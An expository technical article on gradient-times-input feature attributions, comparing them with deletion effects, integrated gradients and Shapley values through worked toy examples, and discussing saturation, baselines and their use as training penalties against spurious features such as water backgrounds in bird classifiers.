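# Gradient-times-input attributions as training signals, and their limits

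## Background: attributions, gradients and Shapley values

An attribution assigns each input of a machine-learning model, or each feature inside the model, a number that estimates how much it contributed to one of the model's outputs. Researchers first used attributions to explain models after training. Some attributions are also quick enough to compute, and smooth enough, to be included in the training objective, where they can change what the model relies on. One of the simplest attributions is gradient times input, which multiplies the derivative of the output with respect to a feature by the feature's value.

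A bird classifier shows why anyone would train on such a quantity. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In their training set, which they called Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network, ResNet50, reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images with the same mix of backgrounds, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where random guessing would get 50%. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images, so the labels did little to make the network rely on the bird.

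Sagawa and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't use attributions. They trained the network to minimise its loss on whichever group was doing worst, and with early stopping this raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. But their method needs a background label for every training image, and it needs some images in which bird and background disagree. Without such images, the labels cannot separate the two explanations. When Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) matched bird and background perfectly in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, standard training scored 51.6% on the worst group. They trace the problem to the training signal, which favours whatever lowers the error and so does not distinguish between two features that lower it equally well.

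*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a less artificial case from medicine, in which a model for prioritising pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers the chance of readmission to hospital. Asthma raises the medical risk, but patients with asthma had received better initial care, which improved their outcomes in the data. Test data from the same hospitals would have contained the same pattern, so a high test score would not have ruled out the error. Ross and colleagues call a model "right for the right reasons" only if its implicit rules generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. Training such a model requires some measure of what it relies on, in addition to its outputs.

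### Models, gradients and backpropagation

A neural network is a function with two kinds of argument. The inputs $x$ change from example to example, while the weights $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. A toy version of the bird classifier has two inputs, $b$ for how clearly the picture shows a waterbird's body and $w$ for how much water it shows, and gives a "waterbird" score

$$s(b,w)=\theta_1 b+\theta_2 w+\theta_3 bw .$$

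Suppose training ends with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A picture with $b=1$ and $w=1$ then scores $1+2+3=6$. The last term is an interaction, a part of the score that appears only when body and water are both present.

The gradient of a function is the list of its partial derivatives, each of which is the rate at which the function changes as one argument changes and the others are held fixed. For this picture, the gradient of the score with respect to the inputs is $\theta_1+\theta_3 w=4$ for the body and $\theta_2+\theta_3 b=5$ for the water. The gradient with respect to the weights is $b$, $w$ and $bw$, all equal to 1 here. Training computes a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are, and uses its derivatives with respect to the weights to move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Explaining one prediction uses derivatives with respect to the inputs, with the weights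 held fixed.

Backpropagation computes both kinds of derivative. The computer runs the network forwards and stores every intermediate value. It then works back from the output, using the chain rule to multiply the derivatives of successive operations and adding the results wherever a value fed into several later operations. In the toy model, the water affects the score directly, which contributes $\theta_2=2$, and through the product $bw$, which contributes $\theta_3=3$ times the product's derivative, $b=1$. The total is 5. In a real network, a single backward pass gives the derivative of one output with respect to every pixel and every weight, and takes about as much computation as a few forward runs.

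Gradients describe small changes. The first-order Taylor expansion turns them into a prediction about the output after a step of size $\delta_i$ in each input:

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i .$$

When both inputs of the toy model drop from 1 to 0.9, the expansion predicts a score of $6-0.4-0.5=5.1$, close to the true score of 5.13. When both drop to zero, it predicts $6-4-5=-3$, while the true score is 0. The approximation is excellent for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones, and removing a feature is usually a large change.

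### Baselines and deletion effects

Removing a feature requires choosing a value to stand for its absence, called the baseline, because a network trained on whole pictures has no way to represent a missing pixel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists the usual choices: a vector of zeros, the average of the data, a random example from the training set, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred copy of an image. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, the gain to explain in the toy picture is 6. If the baseline already contains the bird's body ($b=1$, $w=0$), the gain is $6-1=5$, and all of it comes from the water, the only input that changed. Sarpong and Commey work through the same kind of switch for the function $x_1x_2$ and observe that both results are valid answers to different comparison questions.

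The most direct attribution is the deletion effect, which is how far the output falls when one feature is set to its baseline and the rest are left unchanged. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) calls this method "Occlusion". In the toy model, with zero as the baseline, deleting the body lowers the score from 6 to 2, an effect of 4, and deleting the water lowers it from 6 to 1, an effect of 5. These effects add up to 9, more than the full score of 6, because each deletion removes the interaction and its 3 points are counted twice.

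### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share such joint gains in 1953, for players who cooperate in a game and must divide the winnings. Applied to a model, the players are the features. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ features, and $v(S)$ for the output when the features in a subset $S$ keep their values and the others sit at the baseline, minus the output when every feature does. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

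$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, what it adds when the features in $S$ are already present. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ if all $n$ arrive in random order. So the Shapley value is a feature's marginal contribution averaged over all orders of arrival.

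Two features can be added in only two orders, and each order has weight one half. The toy model scores 0 with neither feature, 1 with the body alone, 2 with the water alone and 6 with both.

| Order of arrival | Body adds | Water adds |
|---|---|---|
| Body, then water | 1 | 5 |
| Water, then body | 4 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The two values sum to 6, the whole score. This illustrates efficiency, the first of Shapley's axioms, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. Symmetry requires that two features with identical marginal contributions in every situation receive the same value. The null-player axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the output. Under linearity, if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

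Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms, and the toy model shows roughly how the proof goes. Any pattern of joint gains is a sum of bonuses, each of which counts only when every feature in a particular group is present. Here the bonuses are 1 for the body, 2 for the water and 3 for the pair. By the null-player axiom, features outside a group get no share of its bonus, and by symmetry and efficiency, the features in the group split it equally. Linearity lets us add up each feature's shares, which gives $1+1.5=2.5$ for the body and $2+1.5=3.5$ for the water, as before.

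The axioms determine how to divide the total, but not what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey contrast two definitions of $v(S)$. One replaces the absent features with reference values, regardless of the other features. The other averages the output over data that match the features still present. The two definitions agree when the features are statistically independent but generally differ when they are not. This matters because we most want an answer when features are correlated, as birds and backgrounds are.

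The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Exact Shapley values require running the model on every subset of the features, and $n$ features form $2^n$ subsets. Twenty features need about a million runs, thirty need more than a billion, and for the 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 picture the number of runs has about 15,000 digits. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit for exact computation at 20 to 25 features. Averaging over a random sample of orders gives an unbiased estimate, but with many features it takes thousands of runs for each input, and halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

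### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is faithful if it agrees with what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it agrees with what people think should matter. Suppose the toy classifier gets most of its score from the water. A heat map centred on the bird would then be plausible but unfaithful. A map centred on the water would look like a mistake, but it would be faithful and far more useful to someone trying to repair the model. Ancona and colleagues cite several studies in which attribution methods gave visually appealing results that were unreliable or misleading.

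When a model is trained on attributions, a person judges what should matter, for example by marking the background as irrelevant, and training pushes the attributions on the background towards zero. By the end, the attributions will agree with the person more or less by construction. The model's behaviour will follow only if the attributions were faithful to begin with and stayed faithful as training changed them. Ross and colleagues argue that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining them should bring that behaviour closer to expert knowledge.

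### What a training loop needs

A training step computes the loss on a small batch of examples, backpropagates and adjusts the weights, and a full run repeats this many thousands of times. An attribution used during training therefore has to take little compute. At a thousand model runs per image, sampled Shapley values would need about 4.8 million runs for one pass through the Waterbirds training set, compared with 4,795 in ordinary training. Ross and colleagues raise the same objection to LIME, a popular method that fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on many perturbed copies of one input. The input gradients they use instead need one extra backward pass.

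The attribution also has to be differentiable with respect to the weights, because the optimiser uses that derivative to find which adjustment would reduce it. In the toy model, the derivative of the score with respect to the water is $\theta_2+\theta_3 b$, so a penalty on its square can be differentiated with respect to both $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$. A list of the ten most important pixels provides no such gradient, because a small change in the weights normally leaves the list unchanged. The attribution must be available at every training step, without waiting for a person or a slow external procedure, because each update changes the model and makes the previous attributions out of date.

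Gradients meet all these conditions, but they are not the only attributions that do. A deletion effect is also differentiable, and computing it for a single feature chosen in advance takes only one more forward pass. Fel and colleagues use both kinds of penalty. Gradients take clearly less compute when there are thousands of features to constrain at once.

### Early history

Penalties on derivatives are older than the use of derivatives as explanations. In an account of his own research, LeCun places double backpropagation first among these penalties. He and Harris Drucker published it in 1991 and 1992 to make the functions that networks learn smoother, and so less sensitive to small distortions of the input. As *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes it, the method adds to the loss a penalty on how fast the loss changes with the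 inputs. Drucker and LeCun had to derive the gradients by hand, which *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) calls tedious, but software now does this automatically. The latter paper also raises the basic objection that a network can satisfy such a penalty only locally, at the training points, without behaving as intended elsewhere.

In *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991) penalised the output's derivatives only in chosen directions. A handwritten 3 remains a 3 when it is slightly rotated or shifted, so the output's derivatives in those directions should be zero, while its derivatives in other directions can be whatever the task requires. They added the unwanted derivatives to the usual objective as a penalty, weighted by a coefficient. On a small curve-fitting problem, their network reached stable performance after 1,300 passes through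 the data, against 8,000 for a network that learned the same invariance from distorted copies of the examples. They called the scheme a language for specifying what generalisations a network should make, which is very close to the purpose of an attribution penalty today.

Gradients were later used to explain a network's output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel, kept only its size, and displayed the result as a saliency map. They credited David Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in 2010. Each map needed one backward pass and no annotation beyond the image labels, yet the maps could be used to locate objects. Their error rate in a public competition was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the fully supervised winner.

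Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found in *Not Just a Black Box* that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improved these maps. They identified the product as the Taylor estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. They were arguing for their own rival method, DeepLIFT, and also pointed out that a gradient can be zero where a feature still carries information.

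Simonyan and colleagues ended their paper with a plan to build saliency maps into training. Ross and colleagues did this in 2017 with a loss that penalises input gradients wherever an annotator has marked the input as irrelevant.

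## What gradient times input measures

Taylor's theorem gives gradient times input an exact meaning and also gives the size of its error. Hold every feature but one fixed, and let feature $i$ fall from its value $x_i$ to zero. For a smooth function,

$$f(x)-f(x_{i\to 0})=x_i\,\partial_i f(x)-\tfrac12\,x_i^2\,\partial_{ii}f(\xi),$$

where $x_{i\to 0}$ is the input with feature $i$ at zero, $\partial_i f$ is the slope in feature $i$, $\partial_{ii}f$ is its second derivative, and $\xi$ is some point between the two inputs. The left-hand side is the deletion effect. The first term on the right is gradient times input, and the last term is the error. It contains only curvature along the feature's own axis, meaning how the slope in feature $i$ changes as feature $i$ itself moves.

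In the toy bird classifier, the score $s=b+2w+3bw$ is linear in the body $b$ when the water $w$ is fixed, and linear in $w$ when $b$ is fixed. Gradient times input therefore equals the effect of deleting either input, even though the two interact. At $b=w=1$, it gives 4 for the body and 5 for the water. Curvature can make the estimate wrong even for a function of one input, such as $x^2$. At $x=3$ the estimate is $3\times 6=18$, but setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by only 9.

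Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the deletion effect as $x_i$ times the average slope between zero and $x_i$. Gradient times input uses the slope at $x_i$ instead of the average.

### Thresholds and flat regions

Many networks consist of linear operations and ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Along any one feature, the output of such a network is a chain of straight segments joined at kinks. The second derivative is zero on every segment and undefined at the kinks, so the formula above no longer applies. Integration by parts gives a version that does. For positive $x_i$,

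$$x_i\,\partial_i f(x)-\bigl[f(x)-f(x_{i\to 0})\bigr]=\sum_k t_k\,\Delta_k ,$$

where the sum runs over the kinks between zero and $x_i$, $t_k$ is the position of a kink, and $\Delta_k$ is the change of slope there.

Two one-line functions show both directions of error. The function $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ stays at zero until $x$ passes a threshold of 1. At $x=2$ its slope is 1, so gradient times input gives 2, but the output has risen by only 1. The function $\min(x,1)$ rises to 1 and then stays there. At $x=2$ its slope is 0, so gradient times input gives 0, although the output has again risen by 1. The flat region beyond $x=1$ is an example of saturation, where a feature has already had its effect and the gradient no longer registers it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this second function, written as $1-\mathrm{relu}(1-x)$, as their main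 objection to gradients. (The two functions add up to $x$, and their errors of $+1$ and $-1$ cancel.)

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, published the Taylor derivation, with its remainder, as a way to choose which parts of an image network to delete. They dropped the remainder mainly because it takes too much computation, and partly because they expected ReLUs to keep it small. But the error can be as large as the effect of the deletion even in a ReLU network, which has no curvature at almost every point.

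### The gradient at the baseline, and the gradient alone

A Taylor expansion can also start at the baseline instead of the input. In *Opportunities and limitations of explaining quantum machine learning*, Gil-Fuster, Naujoks and colleagues (2024) use the name Taylor-1 for the attribution $(x_i-x'_i)\,\partial_i f(x')$, which takes the gradient at the baseline $x'$. It estimates how much adding a feature to an empty input would raise the output, whereas gradient times input estimates how much removing the feature from a full input would lower it. With zero as the baseline, the examples so far give the following results.

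| Function and input | True change | Gradient at the input | Gradient at the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ at $x=2$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Toy classifier at $b=w=1$, both scores added | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Saturation makes the Taylor-1 score too large instead of too small, because Taylor-1 extends the slope at the baseline to the input. Taylor-1 also misses any effect that begins beyond a threshold. In the toy classifier, it leaves out the interaction, which gradient times input counts twice.

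Published accounts confuse gradient times input with Taylor-1. Sarpong and Commey describe gradient times input as the first-order term of an expansion around the origin, which is Taylor-1 with a zero baseline, but their formula takes the gradient at the input. The difference affects which theorems hold. Gil-Fuster and colleagues list Taylor-1 as a method whose scores add up to the output and gradient times input as one whose scores do not. For Taylor-1, they also require the function to be close to linear between baseline and input, a condition the toy classifier does not meet.

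The gradient alone measures something different. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. These are the amounts that one more dollar in each would add to the prediction, which is useful for deciding where to invest next. If the person has 10,000 dollars in the first and 100 in the second, gradient times input gives 10,500 and 1,000, the amounts the two investments contribute to the predicted capital. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and gradient times input a global one.

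Gradient times input is in the units of the output and stays the same if someone records the investments in cents, while the gradient changes by a factor of a hundred. The two are also zero under different conditions. In a picture without water ($w=0$), the water's gradient times input is zero whatever the weights are, but its gradient is $2+3b$, or 5 with the bird in full view. Only a penalty on the gradient itself would act on that value, so an experiment with one penalty is weak evidence about the other.

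### When the scores add up

For a linear model $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+c$, each score is $w_i x_i$, and the scores add up to $f(x)-f(0)$. Ancona and colleagues, in their later paper on Shapley values, prove that for such a model gradient times input, the deletion effect and the Shapley value are equal if the baseline is zero.

The scores also add up in a much larger class of models, ReLU networks without bias terms. (A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs.) Doubling the input of such a network doubles the input to every unit, and since $\mathrm{relu}(kz)=k\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$ for positive $k$, it doubles the output too. In general $f(kx)=k\,f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k=1$ gives

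$$\sum_i x_i\,\partial_i f(x)=f(x),$$

which is Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Sarpong and Commey's remark that the scores are complete only for linear functions is therefore too strict. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, build networks of this kind on purpose by removing the biases, and report only a marginal loss of accuracy. One side effect is that an all-zero input always produces an output of zero.

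Biases break the equality, and the size of the break is known exactly. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that in a ReLU network

$$f(x)=\sum_i x_i\,\partial_i f(x)+\sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j},$$

where the $b_j$ are the biases. For $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ at $x=2$, the input gets 2 and the bias gets $-1$. For $1-\mathrm{relu}(1-x)$ at the same point, the input gets nothing and the constant 1 in front gets the whole output. The books balance in both cases, but only because constants, which are the same for every input, take part of the credit. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show how abrupt the split can be. In a ReLU with a bias of $-10$, the score for $x$ jumps from 0 to just over 10 as $x$ passes 10, while the output has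 barely left zero. In practical networks, Srinivas and Fleuret found, the constants that normalisation layers store from training are often much larger than the explicit biases.

Gradient-times-input scores can add up to the output even when the individual scores are wrong. For example, $\mathrm{relu}(a-b)$ has no bias, and at $a=2$ and $b=1$ its scores are 2 and $-1$, which add up to the output, 1. But deleting $a$ lowers the output by only 1, not 2, because $b$ acts on $a$ just as a bias of $-1$ would. In the toy classifier, by contrast, both scores equal their deletion effects but don't add up to the output.

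Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, break the sum in a different way. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, traced the problem to two components. One is LayerNorm, which rescales a set of activations to mean zero and variance one. Doubling the activations that enter it leaves its output almost unchanged, so $f(kx)\approx f(x)$, and the differentiation that gave Euler's theorem now gives a total close to zero. The exact factor by which the total shrinks is

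$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, about a hundred-thousandth of the total survives. The other component is attention, which mixes the tokens of a text (its words or pieces of words) using weights that it computes from the same tokens. The tokens then enter the output both directly and through the weights, and the total picks up an extra term that depends on how the two vary together. *LibraGrad* (2024) gives the same diagnosis in more general terms: classical architectures are complete once the biases are counted, and transformers lose this through layers that are not locally linear plus a constant.

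In Ali and colleagues' experiments, the summed scores of a transformer that classified handwritten digits were almost anticorrelated with its output. They fixed most of this problem by treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants during the backward pass. The corrected scores describe a slightly different change, in which a word is removed but the attention pattern it helped to create stays. To test how well the scores ranked words in movie reviews, Ali and colleagues started from a blank sentence, restored the words from the highest score to the lowest, and measured the area under the curve of the probability of the correct class, where higher is better. A random order scored 0.664, plain gradient times input 0.847 and the corrected version 0.908, so scores can rank words usefully even when their total is meaningless.

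### Saturation in trained networks

Saturation also occurs in real networks. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes a photograph that Inception, a 22-layer image network, classified as a fireboat with a probability of 0.999961. Gradient times input, summed over all pixels and colours, came to 0.000046. The resulting map highlighted pixels below a bridge, which have no evident connection with the boat. When the researchers gradually dimmed the photograph towards black, the probability hardly changed until the brightness fell to about a fifth of the original.

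Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, dimmed thirty randomly chosen images in the same way. The top class's probability flattened out for all of them as brightness increased, for most of them by a fifth of full brightness. They also used a picture of a reflex camera to test directly whether a gradient map could be trusted. Most of the large gradients lay to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the network's score for "reflex camera" slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the high score did not depend on them.

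One hypothesis is that the gradient of an important feature shrinks only after the network has learned the feature well. If this is true, it would be a problem for anyone who trains on attributions, because the features a model has learned most thoroughly would have the smallest scores.

Gradient times input can estimate the deletion effect correctly even when a network is saturated. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje describe a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero for each. Removing either input also changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the output at its maximum. Gradient times input therefore matches the deletion effect exactly, but the deletion effect is zero for both inputs even though together they account for the whole output. The Shapley value would assign half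 of the output to each.

### Tokens, activations and concepts

The formula carries over to anything inside a model that has a value and a gradient.

| What changes | Score | Change in output that it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding $e$ of one token becomes zero | $\langle\nabla_e f,\,e\rangle$ | Output lost |
| An activation $z$ loses its component along $v$ | $\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle\,\langle z,v\rangle$ | Output lost |
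| An activation $h$ becomes $h'$ | $\langle\nabla f(h),\,h'-h\rangle$ | Output gained |

Angle brackets stand for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

A language model represents each token by an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. No single number means much to a reader, so Ali and colleagues add up the gradient-times-input products for all of them to get one score per token. Positive and negative products can cancel in this sum. The error now depends on curvature along the straight line from zero to the embedding, which includes interactions among the embedding's own dimensions. The zero vector is also an odd stand-in for a missing word. Ali and colleagues' embeddings contain the word's position as well as its identity, and setting the embedding to zero removes both.

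To score a concept such as "water background", Fel and colleagues split the network at a chosen layer. The network up to that layer turns the picture into an activation $z$, and the rest, the readout $s$, turns $z$ into the number to be explained. A unit vector $v$ marks the direction in which activations move when the background changes from land to water. Gradient times input multiplies the slope of $s$ along $v$ by the component of $z$ along $v$, which estimates how much $s$ would drop if that component were deleted. The estimate's error is $\tfrac12\langle z,v\rangle^2$ times the curvature of $s$ along $v$. For a readout with no curvature, $s(z)=\langle w,z\rangle+c$, Fel and colleagues prove that the gradient alone, gradient times input and the effect of deletion are each zero exactly when $\langle w,v\rangle=0$, as long as the activations vary along $v$. With a curved readout, one of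 these measures can be zero when another is not.

Here too, a coordinate of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is absent. If pictures with land backgrounds have a coordinate of 3 along $v$ and pictures with water backgrounds have a coordinate of 5, zero corresponds to neither background. One alternative that Fel and colleagues test avoids this by giving $z$ the coordinate of another example.

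The last row of the table describes replacing one activation with another, usually from a run on a different input. Attribution patching uses one gradient to estimate the effects of many such replacements. As with ordinary inputs, the estimates depend on which of the two runs supplies the gradient.

### The choice of baseline

Gradient times input implicitly uses zero as its baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje point out that multiplying by $x_i$ measures the distance from zero, and that any other baseline changes the factor to $x_i-x'_i$. What zero means depends on how the data was prepared. Suppose a medical model's risk score rises by 0.1 per year of age around an 80-year-old patient. With age in years, zero stands for a newborn, and the patient's age gets a score of 8. Many pipelines first subtract the average, say 60, and divide by the spread. Zero then stands for a 60-year-old,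 and the same model gives the patient's age a score of 2.

Black pixels are zeros in many image formats, and with a black baseline they always get a score of zero, even when a dark shape identifies the object. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje used a baseline of zeros for handwritten digits on a black background. For DNA sequences, they used the usual frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. They advise asking what one wants to measure differences against. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend checking that the network's score at the baseline is close to zero, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole prediction.

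Choosing a better baseline cannot fix saturation, because the baseline changes only the factor that multiplies the gradient. For $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$, the gradient is zero, so the score is zero for every baseline.

### The choice of output

Gradient times input can explain a classifier's logit, probability or loss. The logit is the raw score for a class. A squashing function turns the logit into a probability, and the loss measures how far that probability is from the correct label. If the toy score $s=6$ is a logit, the probability of "waterbird" is $1/(1+e^{-6})$, or about 0.9975. The table compares gradient times input with the true deletion effect for all three quantities.

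| Output | Body, estimate | Body, true | Water, estimate | Water, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Probability | 0.010 | 0.117 | 0.012 | 0.266 |
| Loss, correct label "waterbird" | −0.010 | −0.124 | −0.012 | −0.311 |
| Loss, correct label "landbird" | 3.99 | 3.88 | 4.99 | 4.69 |

The estimate is exact for the logit. For the probability, it is too small by a factor of 12 for the body and 22 for the water, because the squashing function is nearly flat at 0.9975. The estimate for the loss is also too small when the classifier is right, but the scores are large when it is confidently wrong. Within one picture, the ratio of body to water is 4:5 in every row, because the slope of the squashing function or the loss multiplies both scores equally. The scale varies enormously between pictures, so a training penalty on probability attributions would have almost no effect on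 examples that the model already classifies confidently.

The fireboat's tiny total comes largely from this effect. To convert from probability to log-odds, the two-class equivalent of a logit, we divide the gradient by $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.000039. The total becomes roughly 1.2, while the log-odds are about 10.2. This is much closer in proportion, but most of the score is still missing. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's earlier paper supports this result, since it found that Inception's scores before the squashing function also flattened, as did the activations of intermediate layers.

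Molchanov and colleagues had to use the loss because they wanted to know which parts of a network were unnecessary. They note that after enough training the average gradient of the loss tends to zero, so signed scores averaged over the data carry little information. They therefore take the absolute value of each example's score before averaging.

In a model with several classes, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so part of a single logit's attribution may reflect something that doesn't affect the prediction. Differences between logits do not have this problem. When Ali and colleagues looked for gender bias in a sentiment classifier, they explained the positive output minus the negative one. Fel and colleagues use a class logit for their image classifiers and, for language models, a preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours one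 response over another.

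## How it differs from the Shapley value

In the toy bird classifier, gradient times input gives 4 to the body and 5 to the water, while the Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.5. In general, the difference between the two attributions has two parts:

$$x_i\,\partial_i f(x)-\phi_i=\underbrace{x_i\,\partial_i f(x)-D_i}_{\text{curvature}}+\underbrace{D_i-\phi_i}_{\text{interactions}},$$

where $D_i$ is the deletion effect of feature $i$ and $\phi_i$ is its Shapley value. The first part is the Taylor error, which comes from bends in the output along the feature's own axis. The second part arises because the deletion effect is a feature's marginal contribution when every other feature is present, while the Shapley value averages over all the orders in which features could arrive.

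The table below compares attributions for three functions at the input $(1,1)$, with zero as the baseline. It includes integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

| Function | Gradient times input | Deletion effect | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_1+2x_1x_2$ | 5, 2 | 5, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| $\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
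| $x_1x_2^2$ | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | ⅓, ⅔ | ½, ½ |

In the first function, the product term contributes 2 to the output. Deleting either feature removes the whole term, so gradient times input gives each feature the full 2, and the scores add up to 7 although the output is only 5. The Shapley value gives each feature 1 for this term.

The second function is the saturated network of Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, in which either feature can stand in for the other. The interaction between the features is −1, because together they add 1 instead of 2. The deletion effect assigns the full −1 to each feature, which cancels what each contributes by itself, while the Shapley value assigns half to each. If a classifier could recognise a waterbird equally well from the body or from the water, the deletion effect would therefore be zero for both on a typical training picture, and a penalty on the water's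 score would have no influence.

The third function has both gaps. For $x_2$, gradient times input gives 2, the deletion effect is 1 and the Shapley value is ½. Curvature accounts for 1 of the 1½ difference between gradient times input and the Shapley value, and the interaction accounts for the remaining ½.

These cases also show when the methods agree:

| | No interactions | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
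| **No curvature** | All three agree | Gradient times input equals the deletion effect, but not the Shapley value |
| **Curvature** | The deletion effect equals the Shapley value, but not gradient times input | All three usually differ |

Ancona and colleagues prove that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, like gradient-times-input, give exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline. The same holds for any other fixed baseline, provided that every method uses it.

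*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three effects by how much they include of a feature's interactions with other features. The pure effect is what the feature adds to an empty input, without any interactions. The full effect is what deleting the feature takes away, including all its interactions. The Shapley value lies between the two because it splits each interaction equally among the features involved. Gradient times input estimates the full effect, while Taylor-1, which uses the gradient at the baseline, estimates the pure effect.

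These effects can even differ in sign. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect, while its Shapley value and deletion effect were both positive. By itself, the word made the text seem more negative, but with "bad" and "enjoyable" present, it helped reverse the criticism.

A feature can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect the output. For $x_2-2x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the Shapley value of $x_2$ is $1-1=0$, but deleting $x_2$ changes the output by 1, and its gradient times input is nonzero. A penalty on the Shapley value can therefore miss a dependence on a feature whose own contribution cancels its share of an interaction, while a penalty on gradient times input can miss a dependence on redundant features.

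### Sharing out the terms of a Taylor series

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed account of both gaps. It expands the model's output in a Taylor series around the baseline. With a baseline of zero, each term is a constant times a product of powers, such as $x_1^2x_2x_3^2$. A term that contains one feature is an independent effect, and a term that contains several is an interaction. The sum of all the terms that contain exactly the features in a group is the group's Harsanyi dividend. This is the bonus from the proof of Shapley's theorem, the part of the output that appears only when the whole group is present.

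Each attribution method then amounts to a rule for sharing out the terms. Consider a term in which feature $i$ has the power $\kappa_i$, the powers add up to $d$, and $m$ different features take part. Feature $i$ receives the following multiple of the term:

| Attribution | Multiple of the term | For $x_1x_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $\kappa_i$ | 1, 2 |
| Deletion effect | $1$ | 1, 1 |
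| Integrated gradients | $\kappa_i/d$ | ⅓, ⅔ |
| Shapley value | $1/m$ | ½, ½ |

Deng and colleagues proved the results in the last three rows. The first row follows from multiplying the derivative of $x_i^{\kappa_i}$ by $x_i$, which gives $\kappa_i x_i^{\kappa_i}$. The gradient-times-input scores for each term therefore add up to $d$ times the term. The deletion effects add up to $m$ times the term, and the scores from the other two methods add up to the term itself. For a product of ten different features, the gradient-times-input scores add up to ten times the product.

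Deng and colleagues describe gradient times input differently, in a theorem stating that it allocates only a first-order term and leaves out all higher-order terms. This would be true of Taylor-1, because the terms in their system use derivatives at the baseline. But their proof for gradient times input expands the function around the input, and the slope there already includes contributions from all the higher-order terms.

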